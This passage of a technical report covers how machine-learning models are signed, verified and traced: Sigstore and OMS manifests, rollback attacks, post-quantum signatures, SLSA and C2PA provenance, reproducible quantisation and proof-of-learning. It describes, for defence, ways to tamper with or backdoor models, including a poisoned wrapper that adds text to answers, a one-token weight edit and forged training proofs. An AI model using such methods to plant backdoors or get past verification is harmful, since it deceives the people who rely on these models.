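To verify the model, the user's software first checks that the key or certificate belongs to the expected signer and that the signature matches the statement. It then hashes the files on the disk and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM language model. Deleting `config.json` causes verification to fail, even though the weights are intact.

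Publishers could sign each file separately instead, but Red Hat points out that users could then combine genuine files that do not belong together. For example, someone could pair new weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would be valid.

According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), software can hash a very large file faster by hashing portions of it in parallel. A user can also check only the files they intend to load, such as the safetensors copy of the weights and not the pickle copy. This is safe only if the loader ignores the unchecked files.

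### Three changes to a signed package

Suppose a publisher signs version 2 of a model, which has three files. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e… |
| `config.json` | 52af… |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | e09b… |

An attacker with access to the package could change one byte, add a file or substitute an older version. The table also includes attempts to hide the changed byte.

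| What the attacker does | Expected signer? | Valid signature? | Listed files match? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |
| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Adds a file called `None.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes if the software checks only listed files |
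| Replaces everything with the signed version 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes unless the user requires version 2 |

The extra file matters because versions of Diffusers before 0.38.0 could run a file with that name. Software finds it by starting from the folder's contents, but misses it by only going through the manifest line by line. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could reject packages containing files not listed in the manifest.

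Replacing a model with an older version that the publisher also signed is called a rollback, and the older version still passes the signature check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that a different model from the same signer would pass too, and recommends checking the model's name and its version, if the signed statement includes one.

An attacker can also delete the signature. Software that skips the check when the signature is missing would then load anything. Kliukovkin argues that the software should refuse to start after any verification error, including a crash. This lets an attacker take a service offline by deleting one small file, but that is better than serving an unchecked model.

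### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

Publishers sign with a private key, which they keep secret, and users check the signature with the matching public key. OMS supports several ways for users to learn who owns that key.

| Method | How users identify the signer | What an attacker needs to forge a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | They get the public key from the publisher beforehand | The private key |
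| Self-signed certificate | They get the certificate from the publisher beforehand | The private key |
| Certificate from an authority | They trust an authority that has checked who owns the key | The private key, or a false certificate from the authority |
| Sigstore | They know which account or automated process should sign | Control of that account or process |

A publisher may use the same key or certificate for years. This is simple and needs no outside service during signing, but anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models until users stop trusting the key.

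Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher's software creates a new key pair and logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate linking the public key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the statement, records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

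The certificate has usually expired by the time someone downloads the model, but the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still accept the signature. They have to specify both the account and the company that runs the login service, because the same account name on another service may belong to someone else.

A company can search the log for signatures made in its name. Sigstore presents this as a protection against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had approved it. If someone at the company monitors the log, it can help them detect the insider, but it doesn't prevent the release.

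Users can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log, because Rekor arranges the entries' hashes in a tree. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function. The root of the tree is:

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To prove that C is in the log, the publisher supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The user computes H(C), combines it with those two values and compares the result with a root that the log's operator has signed. In a log of a billion entries, a proof needs about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte, so it fits in the signature file.

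Sigstore records who signed a package but not which registry, or distribution site, it came from. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, McCann (2026) proposes that the registry add its own signature. Users would store a fingerprint of the registry's key in advance, and their software would reject packages from any other registry. If a company keeps a model on a private registry, this would protect it from an impersonator who uploads a different model under the same name to a public registry. None of the eight existing package systems McCann compared required all parts of this arrangement. McCann assumes that nobody has stolen the publisher's or registry's private key.

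### Checking a signature without a network

On an isolated machine, the drive can hold the model files and the signature file, including any certificate and log proof. Everything that the user relies on to judge the signature has to arrive by another route:

- the verification software
- the publisher's public key, or the certificates of the authorities the user trusts
- the name or account of the expected signer
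- the number of the current version
- a list of revoked keys, which users should no longer trust

A public key stored on the same drive as the model is no safer than a hash stored there, because an attacker can replace it too. The software that checks the signature needs the same care, because an altered program could report a valid signature for any file. Staff could install the key and the software during an earlier visit and reuse them for later deliveries.

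Kliukovkin recommends long-lived keys or certificates for isolated systems, on the grounds that Sigstore verification needs access to Sigstore's public services. However, Sigstore describes publishers shipping the log proof with the model. A machine with that proof and a trusted copy of Sigstore's own public keys can check the signature offline, but it cannot search the log for suspicious later entries or detect that Sigstore has replaced its keys.

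Revocation is hard because a signature doesn't show whether its key was later revoked. If someone steals a key on 1 March and the publisher revokes it on 10 March, an isolated machine last updated on 1 February will still accept whatever the thief signs. Stuxnet's stolen certificates posed the same problem.

Staff can carry in a signed list of revoked keys that expires after 30 days, and configure the machine to reject all new models once the list expires. A revoked key then works for at most 30 more days, as long as the machine's clock is right. A shorter limit reduces the danger but requires more frequent deliveries, and a late delivery could delay an urgent update.

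Revoking a key also casts doubt on models that the publisher signed before the theft. A thief with a bare key can put a false date on a signature, so users need independent evidence of when it was made, which Sigstore's log provides. McCann's registries would publish when each of their keys was valid, but a thief with a retired key could backdate a signature to that period. McCann also discusses The Update Framework (TUF), a system for secure software updates that can require signatures from several keys, such as two out of three, so that a thief with only one key cannot meet the requirement.

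Signatures save effort by letting users rely on one key for many releases, but this also means that an old release still passes the check. To prevent rollback, a machine can store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. This does not protect the first installation, and it fails if the signed statement has no version number. Staff could instead obtain the exact hash of the current manifest through a separate channel. That solves both problems, but someone has to do it for every release, and the signature then adds little.

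### What hashing costs

Verifying a signature is quick, but hashing the model takes longer because the software has to read every byte. Kliukovkin measured the time for test files the size of models with about 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Size | Download without hashing | Hash during the download | Hash after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds (7.0% longer) |
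| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds (53.4% longer) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards means reading the file again. The machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep much of the smaller file in memory, but it had to read the larger one from the disk.

The 53.4% figure depends heavily on that disk, which could transfer only about 131 megabytes per second. The second pass over the 140 GB file took 1,186 seconds, a rate of about 118 megabytes per second, so most of that time was probably spent reading. A fast modern disk would shorten the second pass considerably. Someone who copies a model from a slow USB drive can similarly save time by hashing the files during the copy. These tests did not include the time to contact Sigstore.

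*Sentry* moves the hashing to the graphics processor. It reports that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, because standard hash functions work through the data in order. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in pairs until one hash remains.

The fastest version of this method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. Many ordinary processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256, and the largest gain for that function was about 30 times on the main test machine and 52 times on another graphics processor. The fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler version doubled the model's memory use.

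Sentry's hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the publisher has to sign a hash computed with Sentry's method. Sentry's model check covers only the weights loaded into memory, so users have to check the configuration and chat template separately.

Sentry can also check training data after the trainer has shuffled it. It adds the hashes of all the examples and discards any overflow. If three examples have hashes of 7, 5 and 9, and the total wraps around at 16, the result is 21 − 16 = 5 in any order. The check therefore can't detect an attack that only reorders the data. The total is also incomplete until the end of a full pass through the data, when the model has already trained on any altered examples.

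Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar method for graphics processors from several manufacturers. They expect it to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds but publish no table of measurements to support this. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB rather than several minutes.

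### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every one of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, which calls NGC the first major hub to offer signed models at scale. Sigstore proposes that Hugging Face and Kaggle check signatures when publishers upload models and show the result on each model's page. It also suggests that machine learning libraries could sign a model automatically when a trainer saves it.

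Automatic checks are less developed where models are run. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes can check the signature on a packaged program before starting it, but the program often downloads its model after that check. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that verifying these downloads was still largely manual.

One available tool, included in Red Hat's signing product, adds an OMS check to programs that an administrator has marked. It checks a model already in a folder and does not control the download. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the model downloader in KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. The proposal, which KServe's developers were still reviewing in July, includes a setting that only warns when a check fails. Kliukovkin recommends this setting only as a temporary step because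 the unverified model still runs.

There is little evidence on how often individual users verify signatures. Nguyen and colleagues found no automated origin checks in code that used flagged models, which suggests that persuading users to check signatures could be harder than persuading large publishers to sign.

### Does a valid signature make a model safe?

The argument that a signed model is safe depends on four premises:

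1. The signer releases only harmless models.
2. Nobody else can sign in the signer's name.
3. The signature covers everything that affects the model's behaviour.
4. The files that the machine loads are the same ones that the user checked.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, but each can be false while the signature remains valid.

A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one may sign a poisoned model without knowing it. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool, where signed software was malicious because an attacker had manipulated the person responsible for signing. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. The risk of losing that trust deters an established company more than an attacker who can open a new account for every model.

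If a publisher signs a model only at release, an insider may already have altered the weights after training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that investigators can tell whether anything changed in between.

Someone who steals a publisher's long-lived key can produce signatures identical to the publisher's. Sigstore doesn't use long-lived keys, but an intruder who controls the publisher's account or automated training process can still get a new certificate. Doing so leaves an entry in the public log, whereas signing with a stolen key may leave no trace.

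*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what happens when a signature leaves out some of the files. The attack used a metadata file and a wrapper, a script that prepares the user's prompt and edits the model's answer. The wrapper contained a hidden marker. Each time the wrapper ran, it compared the marker and its own text with two values in the metadata. If both matched, it added a banner to the answer, without any change to the model's weights.

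Across 15 models, the added text appeared in 90–100% of cases without any defence. When the signature covered items such as the weights but not the wrapper or metadata, the text still appeared in 73–82% of cases. Scores on six of seven standard tests changed by less than two percentage points, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

The drop to 73–82% is not evidence of partial protection, because a signature on the weights cannot stop a separate script. The paper attributes the variation to how the software displayed, interpreted and filtered the answers. The paper did not test its conclusion that signing and verifying the whole package would block the attack, but it is sound, because any change to the wrapper or metadata would alter a hash in the manifest.

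The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. The published files do not include this key, so someone who only downloaded the package would not trigger the banner unless the attacker also supplied the key. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key, but a reviewer could spot it more easily.

Even a signature on the whole package leaves out a converter's quantised copy and any code that the loader downloads from another repository.

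If a server checks a model at 9:00 and loads it at 9:05, any program that can write to the folder has five minutes to replace the weights. Kliukovkin reduces this risk by giving the model server read-only access, but another program on the same system may still be able to write to the folder. A server that restarts may also reload its stored copy without checking it again.

Software can close most of the gap between checking a model's files and loading them by reading the files into memory once, hashing that copy and loading the model from it. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker could still change the weights on their way to the graphics processor. Sentry hashes the weights after they arrive there, but it cannot detect a bit that someone flips after the hashing.

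These premises can fail, so the Coalition for Secure AI overstates the benefit when it concludes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. If users verify a listed file, a distributor cannot change it unnoticed. The distributor can still offer an old version or add a file, and users will notice only if their software also checks for these changes.

### Signatures that must last for years

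A model installed in a factory may stay in use for a decade or more, and its users may need to check the signature whenever they reinstall it, so the signature algorithm has to remain secure for all that time. Sigstore can sign with ECDSA, and McCann's design uses Ed25519. Both depend on the difficulty of solving a problem about elliptic curves, while the older RSA algorithm depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both problems and work out a private key from the public one.

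If a signature algorithm were broken in 2035, an attacker could forge a signature on a new malicious model, give it an old date, and fool machines that still accept the old public key. A model that someone verified and installed in 2026 would not be harmed. A log entry from before the break can help, but the log's operator also signs the root of its tree. If that signature uses the broken algorithm, users need a copy of the root that they saved before the break.

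In August 2024, NIST published standards for two post-quantum signature algorithms, which resist known quantum attacks. The table compares one version of each with ECDSA.

| Algorithm | What its security depends on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Problems about lattices | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

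The longer signatures can be a burden for websites, which send several each time a browser connects, but 8 kilobytes is negligible next to a model of many gigabytes. SLH-DSA is especially suitable for models because its security relies on a hash function, as the manifest's already does, so the signature adds no new kind of mathematical assumption that could fail. Spoczynski and Melara also call for new hash functions to resist quantum computers. This is less urgent, because known quantum attacks weaken SHA-256 but are still far from able to break it in practice.

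Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature algorithm. The attack significantly weakened HAWK but affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily confirm such an attack by running the attack code against a weaker version of the algorithm and checking that it recovers keys and forges signatures.

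On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and critical systems sooner.

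The companies advise switching to post-quantum standards, which suggests that the weaknesses are in the kinds of algorithm those standards replace, including ECDSA and RSA. The advice does not show that either is broken, or that anyone can forge a signature on a model. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency had called that week for operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same switch.

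Publishers can prepare for quantum attacks by signing each model with both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one. If users require both signatures, an attacker has to break both algorithms. The post-quantum signature gives no protection while a user's software still accepts the older one alone, since an attacker who breaks the older algorithm can forge its signature and leave out the other. Because OMS keeps its signature in a separate file, a publisher can add a second signature to an existing release without changing the model. Isolated machines need the new software and public keys before the older algorithm is broken, because afterwards they could not trust an update that relied on that algorithm's signature.

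## Provenance records and checking them by rebuilding

A valid signature shows who issued a model. A provenance record describes how the issuer made it, for example by fine-tuning a named base model on a named dataset. The issuer can sign this record too, but a signed record may still be false. Users have stronger evidence that the record is true if anyone can repeat the recorded steps and get the same file.

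| Claim | Evidence | Who could deceive the user |
|---|---|---|
| A company issued this file | A signature on the file | Anyone who controls the company's key or account |
| The company made the file in a certain way | A signed provenance record | Whoever ran the process or wrote the record |
| Anyone can confirm how the company made it | A complete record, and a rebuild that gives the same bytes | Whoever supplied the original inputs |

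### Attestations and SLSA levels

An attestation in the in-toto format, which OMS also uses, has a subject that lists files and their hashes and a predicate that contains a claim about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for software builds, defines a predicate for provenance. Google (2023) argued that training a model is a kind of build. Sigstore's *model transparency* project shows how to generate SLSA records for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud.

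A SLSA record names the builder, which is the platform that ran the process, including its software, its hardware and the people who run it. Users have to trust all of these to do the work faithfully and record it correctly. Users should also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub can sign records for its own build service but not for Google's.

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels of protection.

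| Level | Requirement | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record exists, but it may be unsigned or incomplete | None, though it helps people catch mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates each run and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the customer's code | Changes during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen passwords |

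On a training cluster, Level 3 isolation should stop one user from interfering with another's run, as Tian Keyu admitted doing at ByteDance, but it does not stop a customer from training on a malicious dataset. Even Level 3 requires only a best effort to record the files that a build fetches, so a training script could download extra examples that never appear in the record.

Provenance records are still useful after an attack. If someone finds poisoned data in a dataset, a developer can search the records for that dataset's hash and identify the models trained on it.

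### One record for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the developer of the power station's fault-detection model made it by fine-tuning a public model on sensor readings. The table shows the main fields of a SLSA record for that run, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Value | How someone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `model.safetensors`, 91d4…; `config.json`, 08be… | The user compares the hashes with the delivered files |
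| `buildType` | Fine-tuning procedure, version 3 | The user looks up what the other fields mean |
| `externalParameters` | Training repository, branch `main`; job `fault-detector` | The user compares them with the expected values |
| `internalParameters` | Eight graphics processors; driver version | An engineer needs them to repeat the run |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Training code, 4ac9…; base model, 7c1e…; sensor data, d230…; software packages, 66fa… | The user compares each hash with one from its source |
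| `builder` | The developer's training cluster | The user checks that the signer may sign for this cluster |
| `metadata` | Run 1182, with start and finish times | An investigator finds the matching logs |
| `byproducts` | Training log, b57e… | An investigator checks that the log is intact |

The user's software should reject unexpected external parameters. For example, if an intruder started the run with an added option called `extra_data`, the option would appear in the record and the check would fail.

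The learning rate is in a settings file in the training repository, so it is not in the table. SLSA recommends keeping settings in the repository because the repository's hash then covers them too.

The record does not prove that these inputs produced these weights. A dishonest developer could train on different sensor data and still list d230… as the dataset. The user has to trust the developer's cluster or find a way to check the run.

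### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are widely used formats for software bills of materials, and both now cover models and datasets. Such a list helps an organisation find every system that contains a particular model, but the organisation has to trust the supplier to list everything.

In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, after work led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes seven groups of information, which cover the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The minimum contents include hashes, the origin of datasets and a digital signature on the document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies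 Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the entry for each model should describe how its developer produced the weights.

These contents are voluntary (SecurityWeek). Guidance for ordinary software is changing in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate's minimum elements (2026) add the author's signature and a hash for each component.

### C2PA credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for Content Credentials, signed records of how someone made or edited a photograph. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these records to models and datasets. It also proposes signing SPDX files with Content Credentials, because SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned and an attacker could change the hashes in them.

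A credential lists a file's ingredients. For a fine-tuned model, these are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each ingredient can have its own credential, so a user can trace a model back through several generations. Trainers can also issue credentials for checkpoints, the copies of the weights they save during training. Each checkpoint's credential lists the previous checkpoint and the training data.

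An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model, has the same two ingredients as a fine-tuned model. It only works with its own base model, so a user has to verify both the adapter and the base model.

Users have to trust the signer's account of the ingredients. C2PA overstates the protection when it concludes that a model trained on protected data and software can make secure predictions, because the data may have been poisoned before signing. One example in its guidance also uses SHA-1, a hash function that researchers broke in 2017 by making two different files with the same hash. Publishers should use SHA-256 instead.

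### The IETF draft

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it. This report describes the March 2026 version, which Sharif revised in August and which expired in October.

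The first record covers the training data. The trainer hashes every document and combines the hashes in a tree, as Rekor does with its log entries. The record contains the root of the tree, the number of documents, and statements about licences and screening for poisoned data. The trainer can later prove that one document was in the collection without revealing the rest. For the draft's example of 15 million documents, the proof needs about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The tree gives no similar proof that a document was absent.

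Each later record includes the hash of the one before it, so the weights record includes the hash of the data record, and the record for a quantised model includes the hash of the weights record. These links prevent someone from altering an earlier record unnoticed, but they do not prove that training on the data produced the weights. A trainer could sign a record for a harmless dataset, train on a different one and still link the weights to the harmless dataset with valid signatures and hashes.

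For quantised models, Sharif's format records how much the conversion changed each layer, and users should reject models with unusually large errors. This check could expose a careless edit during conversion. Sharif also lists backdoors that quantisation activates as a threat, but the check would probably miss them, because an honest conversion can activate such a backdoor with ordinary rounding errors.

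### What the eight-nation guidance recommends

Guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies recommends that organisations require and maintain bills of materials for AI systems, and choose models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations. It also recommends that they check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved.

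In their advice on datasets, the agencies concede that hashes do not detect changes made before publication, and they refer back to this warning in their advice on models. They expect fuller records of a dataset's history to help, but say these methods are still under development.

The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and build instructions so that users can build the model themselves and check its hash. It does not discuss the cost of training a large model or mention that two untampered training runs often produce different weights. The advice is more practical for quantisation, which an ordinary computer can repeat.

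The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware. Each of these changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the original's. An organisation that does this should verify the original first and then record a new hash for its own version.

### How many quantised models can outsiders verify?

Liu and Tsai call a quantised file independently verifiable if someone else can use the published information to produce a file with the same hash. They define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the number of files that pass this test divided by the number examined. Five inputs determine the converted file:

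- the full-precision weights
- the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor
- the calibration statistics
- the tokenizer, chat template and metadata
- the environment, meaning the software release, compiler, compiler settings and type of processor

Liu and Tsai surveyed 198 popular GGUF repositories, examining one file from each. They checked whether each publisher had disclosed the inputs needed to rebuild the file, and none had. They did not try to rebuild all 198 files.

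The environment was missing from every file's metadata because GGUF has no field for it. No file could have passed on its metadata alone, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler or processor type used for the conversion.

The other inputs were often available. For 148 repositories (74.7%), users could find full-precision weights and any calibration statistics. This figure is generous because it includes fine-tuned models for which the available weights were the parent model's. If the repository itself must supply the full-precision weights, the number falls to 111 (56.1%).

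Despite the rate of zero, a user can still rebuild some of these files by guessing the environment, converting the model and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files, but did not measure how often it would work across the whole sample.

### Why two honest conversions can differ

Computers round the results of calculations, and a compiler can affect when they round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.5129 becomes 1.51 and the answer is 0. If it multiplies and subtracts in one operation, it rounds only at the end and the answer is 0.0029.

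Combining the two operations is called contraction. In llama.cpp, contraction can change the grid spacing the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers stored in the file.

Liu and Tsai converted the same model on an Arm-based Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. Each computer gave the same result every time, but their results differed for three of the four formats tested. Turning contraction off made all four formats match. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

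Another developer had already identified the cause and proposed this fix to the llama.cpp project in July 2026. The proposal was still open in September.

### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories published by bartowski, who discloses more than most converters. The table shows how many tensors matched on the x86 computer.

| Model | Format | Using the model card alone | With the missing settings |
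|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | None needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | No full match |

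The model card was enough to rebuild only one file. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had stored some tensors in formats that differ from llama.cpp's standard recipe, and the card gave only the general label, such as Q4_K_M. Liu and Tsai recovered the actual recipe from the published files.

Seven of the eight files matched on the x86 computer once the recipe and the contraction setting were supplied. Only the recipe mattered there, because that computer's compiler did not use contraction by default. Five of the eight files matched on the Arm computer, where the three Q4_K_M files from Qwen3.5 also needed contraction turned off. Two others differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which does not affect the model's calculations.

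The Qwen2.5-7B file that failed on both computers came from an older llama.cpp release. Its conversion code depends on which instructions the processor supports, and Liu and Tsai could not find the publisher's exact environment.

The method also worked for all 23 formats of Qwen3.5-0.8B and for two files of an IBM model. But bartowski published these too, so the trial does not show how well the method would work with publishers who disclose less.

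Publishers need to release the calibration statistics themselves, with a hash, because the calibration text is not enough for an exact rebuild. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

### What rebuilding cannot catch

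A matching rebuild shows that the converter applied the stated steps to the stated inputs. The full-precision weights could still contain a backdoor, including one that only quantisation activates. A dishonest converter could also choose harmful calibration statistics and disclose them accurately, and the rebuild would still match.

The trial compared only the tensors, partly because the conversion software can write the name of a local folder into the metadata. Its results therefore do not cover the chat template. A user still has to check the template, either by comparing it with the trainer's version or by reading it.

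A near match between a rebuilt model and the original does not rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that about two million small, randomly placed changes, or just under 0.2% of one model's 4-bit weights, could pass as ordinary differences between computers. A planned attack can succeed with far fewer changes. By slightly changing the weights for one token, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical checks flagged the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

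They therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The converter would sign a manifest of all five inputs, and independent rebuilders would publish their results in a transparency log for users to consult. One honest rebuilder could expose a false file. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, already runs continuous rebuild tests that reproduce over 96% of its packages exactly, though reaching that level took a decade of engineering.

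Current record formats do not require enough detail to check a converted model by rebuilding it. SLSA has fields that could hold the calibration statistics and the environment, but it does not require converters to fill them in. Sharif's draft requires a hash of the conversion program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different computer cannot learn from it how to build an equivalent one.

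### Checking only a random sample

A verifier could save work by rebuilding only some blocks of a file. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them and the verifier checks k at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered block.

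Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 10,000 blocks, and a verifier makes 3,000 checks without checking any block twice. The first check has a 0.999 chance of missing the altered blocks. After each miss, the next check is slightly more likely to find one, because fewer unaltered blocks remain. The chance that all 3,000 checks miss is therefore less than 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has at least a 95% chance of finding an altered block. The exact formula gives about 97%, and about 2,590 checks are enough for 95%.

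Sampling saves much less work when the attacker changes fewer blocks. If only one block is altered, the verifier must check 9,500 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, sampling roughly 800,000 blocks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier also has to check the original weights for each sampled block. If the trainer published a single hash for the entire file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to do this. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild where an exact match is possible.

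### Why repeated training runs diverge

Verifying training by repeating it is much harder than verifying quantisation. Training takes far more computing, and honest runs often diverge.

One cause is that rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

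Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow from one training step to the next.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical results even on different types of Nvidia processor. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and records the direction of rounding in close cases so that an auditor can round the same way. They tested it on models with up to 117 million weights.

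### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that tolerates small differences. The trainer saves checkpoints, along with the settings and the examples used between them. The verifier selects some of these intervals, favouring those where the weights changed most, and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. An interval passes if the result is close enough to the checkpoint saved at its end.

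The researchers tested the method on image classifiers with up to about 25 million weights. For a larger model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, storing 1,000 checkpoints would take 14 terabytes.

Forgers can exploit the tolerance for small differences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false proofs with less computation than honest training takes. A forger starts with someone else's finished model and invents a series of checkpoints leading to it. The forger then slightly alters the training examples so that repeating the training in each interval roughly reproduces the next checkpoint.

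Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the original method, reported more attacks on it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). They argued that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer must commit to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the examples that the trainer supposedly used just before saving it. Models tend to predict examples better for a short time after training on them, so a poor result suggests that the trainer did not use those examples.

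These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

A few poisoned documents would be hard to find by repeating parts of the training. Suppose a trainer divides a run into 10,000 intervals and secretly adds poisoned documents in 10 of them. By the formula above, a verifier would have to repeat about 2,590 randomly chosen intervals, roughly a quarter of the training, for a 95% chance of repeating an affected one. If all the poisoned documents were in one interval, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training for the same chance.

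### Zero-knowledge proofs

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data require the trainer to show the verifier the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof can keep both secret. The trainer publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the weights and data without revealing them. The trainer then writes the training calculation as a large set of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The equations must hold exactly, so a forger has no tolerance to exploit.

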